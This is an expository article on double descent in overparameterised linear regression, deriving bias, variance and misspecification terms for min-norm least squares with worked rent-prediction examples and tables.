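# When extra parameters lower test error: overparameterisation in misspecified linear models

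## Fitting a linear model with more parameters than data points

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of measurements, with weights fitted to examples whose answers are known. A regression is overparameterised when it has more weights than examples. Statistics textbooks long advised against such models because they can reproduce their examples exactly, including any errors, and so seemed bound to predict badly. Since about 2018, researchers have worked out when these models predict well and when they beat every smaller model, which depends largely on what the smaller models leave out.

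Suppose someone wants to predict the monthly rent of a flat. They have n flats with known rents, the training examples, and for each flat they have p measurements, such as its floor area and its distance from the nearest station. These measurements are the features. The model is

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ + ε

where y is the rent (counted from the average), the x's are the features, and the β's are the coefficients, the unknown weights. The last term, ε, is noise: whatever moves the rent and has nothing to do with the features, such as a landlord in a hurry. It averages zero and has variance σ². Fitting the model means estimating the coefficients from the n examples.

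Training error is the average squared gap between predicted and actual rent over those n flats. Test error is the expected squared gap for a new flat from the same market. No model can bring test error below σ², because the new flat's rent also contains noise. The risk is test error minus σ², which equals the expected squared gap between the prediction and the noiseless rent.

### Infinitely many exact fits

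Least squares, the standard method, picks the coefficients with the smallest training error. With 100 flats and 3 features, there are 100 equations in 3 unknowns. No three numbers satisfy all of them, but a single choice comes closest, unless some feature is an exact linear combination of the others. If X is the table of features, with one row per flat, and y is the list of rents, the least-squares coefficients are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

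Adding features cannot raise the training error, because the larger model can always give a new feature the coefficient zero. At p = 100 there are as many unknowns as equations, and the model fits the training data exactly, including the noise. The point p = n is called the interpolation threshold. If γ = p/n, the threshold is at γ = 1 and overparameterised models have γ > 1.

When p exceeds n, the least-squares formula no longer applies, because XᵀX is a p × p matrix with rank at most n and so has no inverse. Infinitely many coefficient vectors then fit the training data exactly. With 150 features and 100 flats, these solutions form a 50-dimensional family, and adding any vector v with Xv = 0 to one solution gives another. Adding v leaves the predictions for the 100 training flats unchanged, but it can change the prediction for a new flat by any amount. Every solution in the family has zero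 training error, so training error can't be used to choose between them.

The usual choice is the min-norm estimator, which is the least-squares solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Below the threshold there is only one least-squares solution, so the min-norm estimator is the same as ordinary least squares, and one definition covers every value of p. The min-norm estimator is also called "ridgeless" least squares because it is the limit, as λ goes to zero, of ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of squared coefficients to the training error.

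The choice is less arbitrary than it looks, because gradient descent, the basic training algorithm of machine learning, arrives at the same solution. Gradient descent changes the coefficients in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the training error fastest. For least squares one step is

β ← β + tXᵀ(y − Xβ)

with t the step size. The added term is a weighted sum of the rows of X, that is, of the training inputs. If the coefficients start at zero, they therefore remain a weighted sum of the training inputs throughout. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, use this to prove that gradient descent from zero converges to the min-norm solution, provided t is small enough. The steps converge to some least-squares solution, and only one such solution is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Every other exact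 solution differs from it by a vector v with Xv = 0. Such a v is at right angles to all the training inputs, so by Pythagoras adding it makes the coefficient vector longer. From a starting point other than zero, gradient descent ends at the exact fit closest to that starting point, a fact that *Direction Matters* (2020) also derives for the stochastic version of the algorithm, which uses a few examples at a time.

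The smallest case has one example and two features. Let the input be x = (2, 1) and the answer y = 5. Any pair of coefficients with 2b₁ + b₂ = 5 fits exactly, including (2.5, 0), (0, 5) and (−10, 25). The min-norm solution is (2, 1), with a sum of squares of 5. Gradient descent from zero with step size t = 0.1 goes to (1, 0.5), then (1.5, 0.75), then (1.75, 0.875). Each step halves the distance to (2, 1) and stays on the line through the origin and the training input.

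The true coefficients might be (2.5, 0), so that the second feature is irrelevant. The fit then has zero training error but the wrong coefficients. For a new input of (1, −2), the true value is 2.5, but the fitted model predicts 0 because the input is at right angles to the only training example. The min-norm fit predicts 0 in any direction about which the training data carry no information.

### Bias, variance and the null risk

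Risk is the sum of bias and variance. To define them, we keep the training inputs fixed and refit the model many times, drawing fresh noise each time. Bias is the squared distance between the average fit and the truth, and variance is the average squared distance between the individual fits and their average. Both distances are measured between predictions on new inputs.

In the small case, the bias and variance can be calculated exactly. If the features of new inputs have mean zero and unit variance and are uncorrelated, the risk is the squared distance between the fitted and true coefficients. With noise, the training answer is 5 + ε and the fit is (2, 1) × (1 + ε/5). The average fit is (2, 1), which differs from the true coefficients (2.5, 0) by 0.5 in one coefficient and 1 in the other, so the bias is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The variance is σ²/5, where 5 is the squared length of the training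 input.

Dividing by the squared length makes the variance very sensitive to the length of the input. If the example were (0.2, 0.1), which points the same way and is a tenth as long, the bias would still be 1.25 and the variance would be 20σ², a hundred times larger. A short input gives a weak signal, so an exact fit has to scale up the coefficients to reach the observed answer, which also amplifies the noise. In larger problems, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XᵀX plays the role of the squared length. Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021), in *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, attribute the jump in test error near p = n to this eigenvalue, which can be close to zero there. They add that exact fitting alone does not cause the jump, since methods that avoid inverting a nearly singular matrix can fit exactly without it.

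Hastie and colleagues compute bias and variance with the training inputs held fixed, as above. Dar and colleagues also average over the inputs, which moves some of the error from bias to variance but leaves the total unchanged.

The natural benchmark for risk is the null risk, which is the risk of a model that always predicts zero. For uncorrelated features of unit variance, it equals r², the sum of the squared true coefficients, which is also the total signal strength. In the small case r² is 6.25, so the one-example fit, with a risk of 1.25 + σ²/5, has a lower risk than predicting zero whenever σ² is below 25. The example was a lucky one because its input points nearly along the true coefficients. The model would have learned nothing from an input of (0, 1). The signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, is r²/σ². An SNR of 1 means that signal and noise contribute equally to the variation in y.

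### Double descent, 1989 to 2019

In the textbook account, test error is U-shaped in model size. Small models have high bias because they cannot express the truth, large ones have high variance, and the best size is somewhere between. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, posted in December 2018 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2019, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues extended this curve past the interpolation threshold. Test error first followed the U, peaked at the threshold, and then fell again. They named this shape "double descent".

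For their main experiment, they took 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and computed random wave-like functions of the pixels as features. They fitted a linear model to these features by min-norm least squares, repeating the fit with more and more features. At 10,000 features, where the fit first became exact, the model had no predictive ability as a classifier. With more features, the test error dropped steeply and fell below the lowest error reached with fewer than 10,000. The limiting model with infinitely many features did better than any finite one. The same pattern appeared with other images, speech and text.

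The peak in test error also appeared in nonlinear models. For networks with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits in 10 classes, it came at about 40,000 parameters, the number of examples times the number of classes. Random forests, which average many decision trees, gave a similar curve, although the horizontal axis showed first the number of leaves per tree, then the number of trees.

Belkin and colleagues attributed the second descent to smaller coefficients. A larger model can fit the data exactly in more ways, so it usually has an exact fit whose coefficients have a smaller norm, and such a fit tends to be a smoother function. When they fitted 10 data points with 4,000 random features instead of 40, the suitably scaled norm fell from about 695 to about 159, and the curve was visibly smoother. The mechanism is plausible, but their supporting theorem covers only data without noise,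 so it does not explain why fitting noise exactly should be harmless.

Double descent was observed before it was named. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, cite experiments by Vallet and colleagues in 1989 that showed the peak for min-norm regression as the number of examples varied. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved, in a particular setting, that performance improves away from the peak. In 2000 Duin published curves on real data, plotted against the number of features, that look much like those of 2018.

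Later research has narrowed the claim. *Double Descent Demystified* (2023) notes that some combinations of data and model give one descent, three or more. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, observe that double descent should vanish under appropriate regularisation, which restrains the fit, for example by penalising large coefficients or stopping the training early. They suggest this is why studies of how language models improve with size generally do not show it. Dar and colleagues do not count the main training of large language models as a typical case, since these models often pass over their data only once or a few times and need not fit it exactly. The mathematics is rigorous for linear regression and a few related models, but *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a review from November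 2026, still describes a complete theory as elusive.

### The lowest point of the curve

Test error can fall from a very high peak and still end above that of the best small model, so a second descent alone is not a reason to use a large model. Two simulations by Dar and colleagues show that the best model can be on either side of the peak. Both used 32 training examples, up to 128 features and the min-norm estimator. In the first, most of the signal was in the 20 or so features that also varied most, and the lowest test error came with more than 32 features (p > n). In the second, most of the signal was in features 21 to 38, which varied less. Test error again peaked and descended, but the best model had fewer than 32 features.

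Misspecification is part of why extra parameters lower test error in many cases. A model is misspecified when it cannot express the best predictor, which for a linear model usually means that it lacks some relevant features. The missing part of the signal acts like extra noise in the training data, and adding features reduces it.

Statisticians studied omitted variables long before the term "double descent" existed. Breiman and Freedman (1983), in *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?*, worked out the number of variables, p, that minimises the expected squared prediction error, and found it to be a small fraction of the number of data points, n. Their analysis did not cover p > n, so it could not have found a better model there. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, extended the analysis of the same model, with normally distributed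 features and noise, to p > n. If the most useful variables enter first, as Breiman and Freedman assumed, the best model still has at most n variables. If the variables enter in random order and the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, the best model uses all the variables.

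## The baseline: a model that contains the whole signal

Suppose first that the model has every relevant feature. In the rent example, the p measurements then determine the rent up to noise. Suppose also that the features are isotropic, meaning that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, here 1. Hastie and colleagues let n and p grow together so that p/n approaches a fixed γ. They show that the risk of the min-norm estimator approaches

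σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1

where r² is the total signal strength. Below the interpolation threshold the whole risk is variance. Above it, r²(1 − 1/γ) is the bias and σ²/(γ − 1) is the variance. The formula for γ < 1 was already known in random matrix theory.

The theorem assumes fairly little about the features. They must be independent of each other, with mean zero and without very heavy tails, but they need not follow a normal distribution. The theorem also assumes that the total signal r² stays the same as p grows. The limit holds for almost every sequence of training sets, so in a large problem the risk barely depends on which training set is drawn. With a single training example, it depended heavily on the draw.

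### Bias: how much of the signal lies in the row space

The min-norm estimate is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so it lies in the row space of X, the set of all such sums. If y = Xβ + ε, the estimate is Pβ, the projection of the true coefficients onto the row space, plus a response to the noise that averages zero. The average estimate is therefore Pβ, and the bias is the squared length of β − Pβ, the part of β at right angles to every training input.

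When p is below n, the training inputs span the whole p-dimensional space, so Pβ equals β and the bias is zero. When p is above n, the inputs span only n of the p dimensions, and the estimate misses the part of β outside that span.

The expected size of the missing part follows from rotational symmetry. Isotropic Gaussian inputs have no preferred direction, so the row space is equally likely to point any way, and the expected share of β's squared length inside it is the same for every β. To find this share, we can project the p coordinate unit vectors onto the row space. The squared lengths of the projections add up to n, the dimension of the row space, so the average share is n/p. The expected bias is therefore r²(1 − n/p), which becomes r²(1 − 1/γ) in the limit.

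In the earlier case of one example and two features, n/p is one half and r² is 6.25, so the bias averages 3.125 over all possible inputs. The input (2, 1) gave a lower bias of 1.25. Non-normal features lack the exact symmetry, but Hastie and colleagues prove that the bias has the same limit.

### Variance: the average inverse eigenvalue

For isotropic features, the variance is

σ² × (1/ℓ₁ + 1/ℓ₂ + …)

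where the ℓ's are the nonzero eigenvalues of XᵀX. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the training inputs along one direction. With the single input (2, 1), the only nonzero eigenvalue was 5 and the variance was σ²/5.

Dividing XᵀX by n gives the sample covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues, s = ℓ/n, are the variances of the training inputs along p perpendicular directions. For γ < 1, the expression above equals σ²γ times the average of 1/s.

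New inputs have variance 1 in every direction. If the training inputs did too, every s would be 1 and the variance of the fit would be σ²γ, or σ²p/n. This is nearly right when n is far larger than p. When p is a sizeable fraction of n, chance always makes the training inputs vary little in some directions and a lot in others.

The Marchenko–Pastur law, from 1967, describes this spread. As n and p grow with p/n approaching some γ below 1, the eigenvalues s fill the interval from s₋ = (1 − √γ)² to s₊ = (1 + √γ)², with density

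f(s) = √((s₊ − s)(s − s₋)) / (2πγs)

At γ = 0.5 the interval runs from about 0.086 to 2.91, so along one direction the training inputs have less than a tenth of the variance of new inputs. The fit estimates its slope in that direction from a narrow range of inputs and then applies it to a range more than three times as wide, which magnifies the effect of any error in the slope.

The eigenvalues average 1 for every γ, but their inverses average more than 1 because the small eigenvalues have very large inverses. To find that average, let m(z) be the average of 1/(s + z), where z is a positive number. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, m solves the quadratic equation

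γz·m² + (1 − γ + z)·m − 1 = 0

As z goes to zero, this becomes (1 − γ)m = 1, so the average inverse eigenvalue is 1/(1 − γ) and the variance is σ²γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.5, the average inverse is 2 and the variance is σ², twice what equal eigenvalues would give. At γ = 0.9, the average inverse is 10 and the variance is 9σ².

Correlation between the features does not change this result, because a correlation that compresses the training inputs along some direction compresses new inputs equally, and the two effects cancel. Above the threshold they no longer cancel, and the risk depends on how the signal aligns with the correlations.

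For γ > 1, p − n of the eigenvalues of XᵀX are zero, and the variance involves only the other n. These are also the eigenvalues of XXᵀ, the n × n matrix of inner products between training inputs. XXᵀ has the same form as XᵀX with examples and features swapped, so the Marchenko–Pastur law applies to XXᵀ/p with the ratio n/p = 1/γ, which is below 1. The average inverse eigenvalue of XXᵀ/p is therefore 1/(1 − 1/γ) = γ/(γ − 1). Multiplying by n, the number of eigenvalues, and dividing by p gives 1/(γ − 1) for the sum of the inverse eigenvalues of XXᵀ, so the variance is σ²/(γ − 1).

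When the features are normally distributed, the variance has an exact formula at finite n and p. Belkin and colleagues show in their 2020 paper that its average over training sets is σ²n/(p − n − 1) when p is at least n + 2. They write the variance as σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. Each entry is the inverse of the squared length of the part of one training input that is orthogonal to the other n − 1 inputs. This part lies in a space of p − n + 1 dimensions, so its squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with p − n + 1 degrees of freedom. The inverse of such a variable has mean 1/(p − n − 1), and summing over the n entries and multiplying by σ² gives the formula.

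The limiting formula is accurate except near the threshold. With 100 examples and 200 features, the exact variance is 1.01σ² and the limiting formula gives σ². With 102 features, the exact variance is 100σ², but the formula gives 50σ².

### The peak at the interpolation threshold

As γ approaches 1 from either side, the variance goes to infinity. The lower end of the Marchenko–Pastur interval is 0.25 at γ = 0.25 and about 0.003 at γ = 0.9, and it reaches zero at γ = 1, as *Memorizing without overfitting* (2020) also finds. At γ = 1 the density near zero behaves like 1/(π√s), so the average of 1/s is infinite.

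In the chi-squared argument, when p = n, only one direction is orthogonal to all the other training inputs, and each input's component in that direction is often close to zero. When that happens, fitting the noise in that example requires very large coefficients, as it did with the short input (0.2, 0.1).

With normal features, the exact variance is infinite when p is n − 1, n or n + 1. The case of one example and two features is therefore inside the peak. Its variance, averaged over all inputs, is infinite because inputs with very small norm are common enough.

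Bias contributes nothing to this peak, because it is zero below the threshold and rises gradually from zero above it. This is particular to the linear model. *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019) analyses linear fits to random nonlinear functions of the inputs, the kind of model that Belkin and colleagues had fitted to handwritten digits. In these models, both bias and variance go to infinity at the threshold.

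The peak does not require isotropic features. *A Universal Trade-off Between the Model Size, Test Loss, and Training Loss* (2022) cites a lower bound for the min-norm estimator, σ²n/(p − n + 1), that makes no assumption about the data distribution. At p = n the bound is σ²n, so a larger data set makes the peak higher. The paper notes that any nonzero regularisation, such as a ridge penalty, makes the peak finite.

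### Why variance and coefficients shrink beyond the threshold

Past the threshold, the variance falls as features are added, even though each one gives the model another way to fit the noise. Adding features lengthens each training input in directions that the other inputs do not share, so a smaller change in the coefficients is enough to fit the noise in that input's label. For isotropic features, the variance is the average squared size of the change that the noise causes in the coefficients.

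Hastie and colleagues explain it through the norm of the solution. More columns in X let the fit spread the same prediction over more coefficients, which lowers the sum of squares. As an extreme case, a coefficient of 1 on one feature has a square of 1, while coefficients of one half on two identical copies of the feature give the same prediction and a sum of squares of one half. For isotropic features, the expected sum of squared coefficients approaches

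r² + σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1

r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1

It rises up to the threshold, where it is infinite, then falls towards zero. The noise term equals the variance on both sides of the threshold. Above the threshold, the signal term r²/γ equals r² minus the bias.

Norm and risk are so closely tied that one determines the other on each side of the threshold. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, work out the relation. If N is the sum of squared coefficients, the risk below the threshold is N − r². Above it, the risk is

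√((N − r² + σ²)² + 4r²σ²) − σ²

The risk is lowest at N = r² − σ², if r² > σ². As p grows beyond the threshold, the norm and the risk at first fall together. Once N drops below r² − σ², the risk rises again because the fit loses more signal than noise. A small norm alone is therefore not evidence of a good fit, since predicting zero gives the smallest norm.

Wang and colleagues also compare models with the same norm on opposite sides of the threshold. In their experiments with random features, the overparameterised model had the lower risk. For isotropic features and a model that contains the whole signal, their formulas give a lower risk for the underparameterised model. With r² = 5, σ² = 1 and N = 7, the risk is 2 below the threshold (at γ = 0.67) and about 4.4 above it (at γ = 1.31).

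### The risk curve at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5

With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the null risk is 5 and the limiting formulas give these values:

| γ | Bias | Variance | Risk | Sum of squared coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 5.33 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 | 14.55 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 1.81 | 2.24 | 1.24 | 3.47 | 4 |
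| 3 | 3.33 | 0.5 | 3.83 | 2.17 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 0.61 |

Above the threshold, the risk first falls because the variance drops quickly, then rises because the bias keeps growing. The two effects balance where the slopes r²/γ² and σ²/(γ − 1)² are equal, at γ = √SNR/(√SNR − 1). For an SNR of 5 this is √5/(√5 − 1), or about 1.81, and the risk there is about 3.47. The finite-sample formula gives 3.48 for 200 examples and 362 features, so the limit is already a good approximation at that size.

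This is only a local minimum. The global minimum is at γ = 0, where the model has a negligible number of parameters per example and neither bias nor variance. At an SNR of 5, every model with p below about 78% of n has a lower risk than the best overparameterised one.

Whether the fit does better than predicting zero depends on the SNR:

- Below the threshold, the risk is lower than the null risk when γ is less than SNR/(SNR + 1), which is 0.83 for an SNR of 5.
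- Above the threshold with an SNR greater than 1, it is lower when γ is greater than SNR/(SNR − 1), which is 1.25 for an SNR of 5.
- Above the threshold with an SNR of 1 or less, it is never lower. The risk falls steadily towards the null risk as γ grows, but stays above it.

When γ > 1, the fit retains r²/γ of the signal and adds σ²/(γ − 1) in variance, so it beats the null risk only if the first term is larger. Since 1/(γ − 1) is always larger than 1/γ, this requires r² > σ². At the best γ, the fit's risk is (r − σ)² below the null risk. This gain is about 1.53σ² for an SNR of 5 and vanishes as the SNR approaches 1.

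### A different prediction problem at each γ

Changing γ also changes the prediction problem, because r² stays at 5 while the number of relevant features changes. With n = 100, the rent depends on 25 features at γ = 0.25, and their squared coefficients average 0.2. At γ = 2 it depends on 200 features, whose squared coefficients average 0.025. The model with 200 features therefore predicts rents in a different market, rather than using more information to predict the same rents. Part of the rise in bias beyond the threshold comes from spreading the same total signal over more features, which makes the problem harder.

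One way to keep the problem the same is to fix p and vary n. With 200 features, all of them relevant, the risk is 4.61 for 20 examples and 3.47 for 110. It rises to 5 at 160 examples and is infinite at 200, then falls to 1 at 400. Between 110 and 200 examples, more data make the predictions worse. Vallet and colleagues found the peak in this form in 1989. Varying n shows when an unregularised fit wastes data, but not how many features to include.

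The target can also stay the same while p grows if every added feature is irrelevant. The limiting risk depends on the coefficients only through r², so it doesn't matter whether the signal is spread over all p features or confined to a few. The curve then describes a model that has all the relevant features from the start and gains only irrelevant ones, so, as expected, the smallest model has the lowest risk.

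When someone chooses how many features to include, the target usually stays the same, and the features that a small model leaves out carry some of the signal. The small model then has an error that σ²γ/(1 − γ) does not include.

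## Omitted features: what misspecification adds to test error

To compare models of different sizes on the same rents, we can split the features that determine the rent into those that the model includes and those that it omits:

y = xᵀβ + wᵀθ + ε

Here x is the list of p included features, with coefficients β, and w is the list of omitted features, with coefficients θ. As before, ε is noise with variance σ². The included features might be floor area and distance to the station, and the omitted ones the age of the building and the view. We observe x and y for n flats but not w, so the min-norm estimator uses x alone. The risk is still the expected squared difference between the prediction and the noiseless rent, which is now xᵀβ + wᵀθ. Adding a feature to the model moves it from w to x without changing the rents.

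### Splitting the risk

Let m(x) be the average noiseless rent of all flats that share the same included features x. No prediction based on x alone has a lower expected squared error than m(x). For any estimator fitted without w, Hastie and colleagues show that

risk = E[(prediction − m(x))²] + E[(m(x) − noiseless rent)²]

where E averages over new flats and over the rents in the training data.

The prediction misses the noiseless rent by A + B, where A is the prediction minus m(x) and B is m(x) minus the noiseless rent. The squared error is therefore A² + B² + 2AB. For fixed training data, A is the same for all new flats with the same x, because the prediction depends only on x and the training data. B averages zero over these flats, because m(x) is their average rent. The product AB therefore averages zero for every x, which leaves only the averages of A² and B².

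The average of B² is the misspecification bias. Suppose the only omitted feature is whether a flat has a lift. Half of all flats have one, it adds 100 to the monthly rent, and the included features are independent of it. Then m(x) is 50 too low for flats with a lift and 50 too high for the rest, so the misspecification bias is 50² = 2,500, however many flats the training data contain and whatever method fits the model. This bias cancels when we compare the test errors of two estimators that use the same features, but not when we compare a small model with a large one.

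The average of A² is the risk of an ordinary regression whose target is m(x).

### Omitted signal as extra noise

Suppose that all features, included and omitted, are independent with mean zero and unit variance. Then x carries no information about w, and m(x) is simply xᵀβ. The training rents are

y = xᵀβ + δ, with δ = wᵀθ + ε

The combined term δ has mean zero, is independent of x, and has variance σ² plus the sum of the squared θ's. Regressing y on x is therefore the same problem as in a model with no omitted features, but with a smaller signal and more noise.

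Let r² be the total signal, which is the sum of all squared coefficients in β and θ, and let κ be the share that belongs to the included features. The baseline formulas then give the average of A² after two substitutions:

r² becomes r²κ

σ² becomes σ² + r²(1 − κ)

The misspecification bias is r²(1 − κ), the signal of the omitted features. Adding it gives the limiting risk that Hastie and colleagues derive for n and p growing together with p/n approaching γ:

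r²(1 − κ) + [r²(1 − κ) + σ²] × γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1

r²(1 − κ) + r²κ(1 − 1/γ) + [r²(1 − κ) + σ²] / (γ − 1) for γ > 1

Omitted features affect test error only through their total signal, whether there are ten of them or infinitely many. The features need not be normally distributed, but the theorem requires somewhat thinner tails than the baseline result does.

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. The last two columns show their values for r² = 5 and σ² = 1, first for a small model that captures 40% of the signal and then for a large one that captures 90%.

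| Term | γ < 1 | γ > 1 | γ = 0.5, κ = 0.4 | γ = 3, κ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecification bias | r²(1 − κ) | r²(1 − κ) | 3 | 0.5 |
| Bias | 0 | r²κ(1 − 1/γ) | 0 | 3 |
| Misspecification variance | r²(1 − κ)γ/(1 − γ) | r²(1 − κ)/(γ − 1) | 3 | 0.25 |
| Noise variance | σ²γ/(1 − γ) | σ²/(γ − 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Risk | | | 7 | 4.25 |

With 100 examples, these are models with 50 and 300 features. If both models had contained the whole signal, their risks would have been 1 and 3.83. With omitted features, the large model has the lower risk. However, predicting zero for every flat gives a risk of 5 (the null risk), which is better than the small model and only 15% worse than what the large model achieves when measured against that null risk. The values of κ are illustrative, and whether a sixfold increase in features raises κ from 0.4 to 0.9 depends on the data.

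Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025), in *Data coarse graining can improve model performance*, reach the same formula from the opposite starting point. They start with normally distributed features that carry the whole signal and discard some before fitting. In simulations with 1,200 examples, an SNR of 4 and between 900 and 1,600 original features, the measured risk agreed well with the formula.

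### Where the misspecification variance comes from

The misspecification variance, the least familiar of the four terms, arises because the included features correlate by chance with the omitted ones in the training data, even when the two sets are independent in the population.

Let W be the table of omitted features for the n training flats, and let X⁺ be the matrix that turns a list of training answers into min-norm coefficients (the pseudoinverse of X). The fitted coefficients are

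X⁺y = X⁺Xβ + X⁺Wθ + X⁺ε

The columns of X⁺W are the coefficients from regressing each omitted feature on the included ones. When p is above n, the included features can fit any n numbers exactly, so on the 100 training flats the age of the building equals a weighted sum of floor area, distance to the station and the other included features. The fit therefore adds these weights, multiplied by the effect of age on rent, to its coefficients. On a new flat, the weighted sum is unrelated to the building's age, which makes the prediction less accurate.

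For one omitted feature of unit variance, the sum of the squared weights approaches 1/(γ − 1), as it does for noise of unit variance. Fitting an omitted feature with coefficient θⱼ therefore adds θⱼ²/(γ − 1) to the test error, and the total over all omitted features is r²(1 − κ)/(γ − 1). With more included features, the weights needed to imitate the omitted one are smaller, so the false match adds less test error.

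### How the terms move as features enter the model

Each added feature with a nonzero coefficient lowers the misspecification bias, on both sides of the interpolation threshold. The noise variance rises before the threshold and falls after it, as in the baseline. The misspecification variance is the omitted signal, which shrinks, times the variance factor that also multiplies the noise. Below the threshold it can rise or fall at first, but it goes to infinity at p = n if any signal is still missing. Above the threshold both factors shrink, so the misspecification variance falls faster than the noise variance.

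The ordinary bias is the only term that grows past the threshold. The fit recovers a share n/p of the included signal, and as p grows that share gets smaller while the included signal gets larger. Hastie and colleagues point out that bias and variance can nevertheless both fall past the threshold, since more features allow a better approximation. For independent features there is a simple condition for this. The two bias terms add up to

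r²(1 − κ) + r²κ(1 − 1/γ) = r²(1 − κ/γ)

The fit recovers r²κ/γ of the signal, which equals n times the average squared coefficient of the included features. Adding features therefore lowers the total bias only if their squared coefficients are larger, on average, than those of the features already in the model. If κ rises from 0.2 to 0.9 while γ rises from 1.25 to 2, the total bias drops from 4.2 to 2.75, and the variance also drops.

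If the features enter in random order, the average squared coefficient stays about the same, and so does the total bias. If the strongest features enter first, the total bias rises as features are added past the threshold, so test error can improve only if the variance falls. The same happens in the worked example, where the total bias rises from 3 to 3.5 between the small and the large model while the total variance falls from 4 to 0.75. The large model has lower test error because its many features dilute the noise and the omitted signal, even though it recovers less of the signal than the small one (1.5 against 2).

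### The exact formula for finite samples

For normally distributed features and noise, Belkin and colleagues give an exact formula for any n and p. Write S for the signal of the included features (r²κ above) and U for the signal of the omitted ones (r²(1 − κ)). The test error, averaged over training sets, is

(U + σ²) × (1 + p/(n − p − 1)) for p ≤ n − 2

infinite for p = n − 1, n and n + 1

S(1 − n/p) + (U + σ²) × (1 + n/(p − n − 1)) for p ≥ n + 2

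Belkin and colleagues call this test error the risk. Hastie and colleagues leave the test noise out of their risk, so theirs is smaller by σ². In the brackets of the formula, the 1 multiplied by U is the misspecification bias, and the 1 multiplied by σ² is the test noise. The fractions give the misspecification variance and the noise variance.

With 100 examples, the formula gives a test error of 8.08 for the model with 50 features and 5.25 for the one with 300. Subtracting σ² = 1 gives risks of 7.08 and 4.25, compared with limiting values of 7 and 4.25. Even with 20 examples and models of 10 and 60 features, the risks are 7.44 and 4.27.

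For p > n, the proof follows the baseline argument with one change. The omitted signal is now added to the noise, and their sum is normal, independent of X and has variance U + σ². The bias is therefore S(1 − n/p) and the variance is (U + σ²)n/(p − n − 1). The formula for p up to n is Breiman and Freedman's.

The formula holds for any choice of p features that does not depend on the training data. Picking the features that correlate best with the training rents would break the independence that the proof uses. Belkin and colleagues also show that the error after training on a single large training set is close to the average with high probability, unless p is close to n.

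Test error can peak at the interpolation threshold even when the labels contain no noise, so a peak in a measured curve does not prove that the labels contain errors. When σ² is zero, the variance is zero and there is no peak if the model omits nothing, but the test error at p = n is infinite if the model omits even a little signal.

### When omitted and included features are correlated

Features in real data are rarely independent. Large flats have more rooms, and old buildings tend to be near the centre. If the model omits the number of rooms, the coefficient on floor area captures part of its effect.

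Suppose one feature, x, is included and another is omitted, with true coefficients β and θ, and the two are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Among flats with a given x, the omitted feature has mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ². The best prediction from x is therefore (β + ρθ)x, and the misspecification bias is θ²(1 − ρ²). With β = θ = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the coefficient on x rises from 1 to 1.8 and the misspecification bias is 0.36, compared with 1 if the features were independent.

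Hastie and colleagues state the general version for jointly normal features. Let Σₓ and Σ_w be the covariance matrices of the included and omitted features, and let C be the matrix of covariances between them, with one row per included feature. The fit then behaves as if the model contained the whole signal and had

coefficients β + Σₓ⁻¹Cθ

noise variance σ² + θᵀVθ, where V = Σ_w − CᵀΣₓ⁻¹C

V is the conditional covariance of the omitted features given x, and θᵀVθ is the misspecification bias. Only the part of the omitted signal that x cannot predict acts as noise, so for given θ and Σ_w, correlation with the included features can lower this bias but never raise it.

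Correlation can still hurt by cancelling part of an included feature's signal. If θ is −1 in the example and nothing else changes, the coefficient on x shrinks to 0.2. The total signal, which is the variance of the noiseless rent, is then 0.4, of which x captures 0.04. With θ = 1, x captured 3.24 of 3.6. The misspecification bias, the part x misses, is 0.36 in both cases, but x captures 10% of the signal when θ = −1 and 90% when θ = 1. With correlated features, κ must therefore be the share of the signal variance that x can predict, rather than a share of the squared coefficients. Nguyen and colleagues define it this way, and show that the misspecification bias equals the loss in signal strength.

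Without normal distributions, m(x) may be nonlinear, and the leftover variation may be larger for some flats than for others. The included features still account for the part of the omitted features' effect that they can predict. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any outcome that is the sum of an effect of X and an effect of omitted variables Z, the function of X with the lowest squared error is the true effect of X plus the average effect of Z given X. The second term vanishes if X and Z are independent.

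They treat this absorption as a fault because they want to know what X itself does. One of their examples is a network that predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans. Misuse is correlated with sex for social reasons, and a network that can infer sex from the scan will assign a higher probability to any male-looking brain. In their simulations, the error in the estimated effect persisted as the training set grew. But the absorbed part helps predict new cases from the same population, because it lowers the misspecification bias. It can make predictions worse if the correlation between X and Z differs in the population where someone uses the model.

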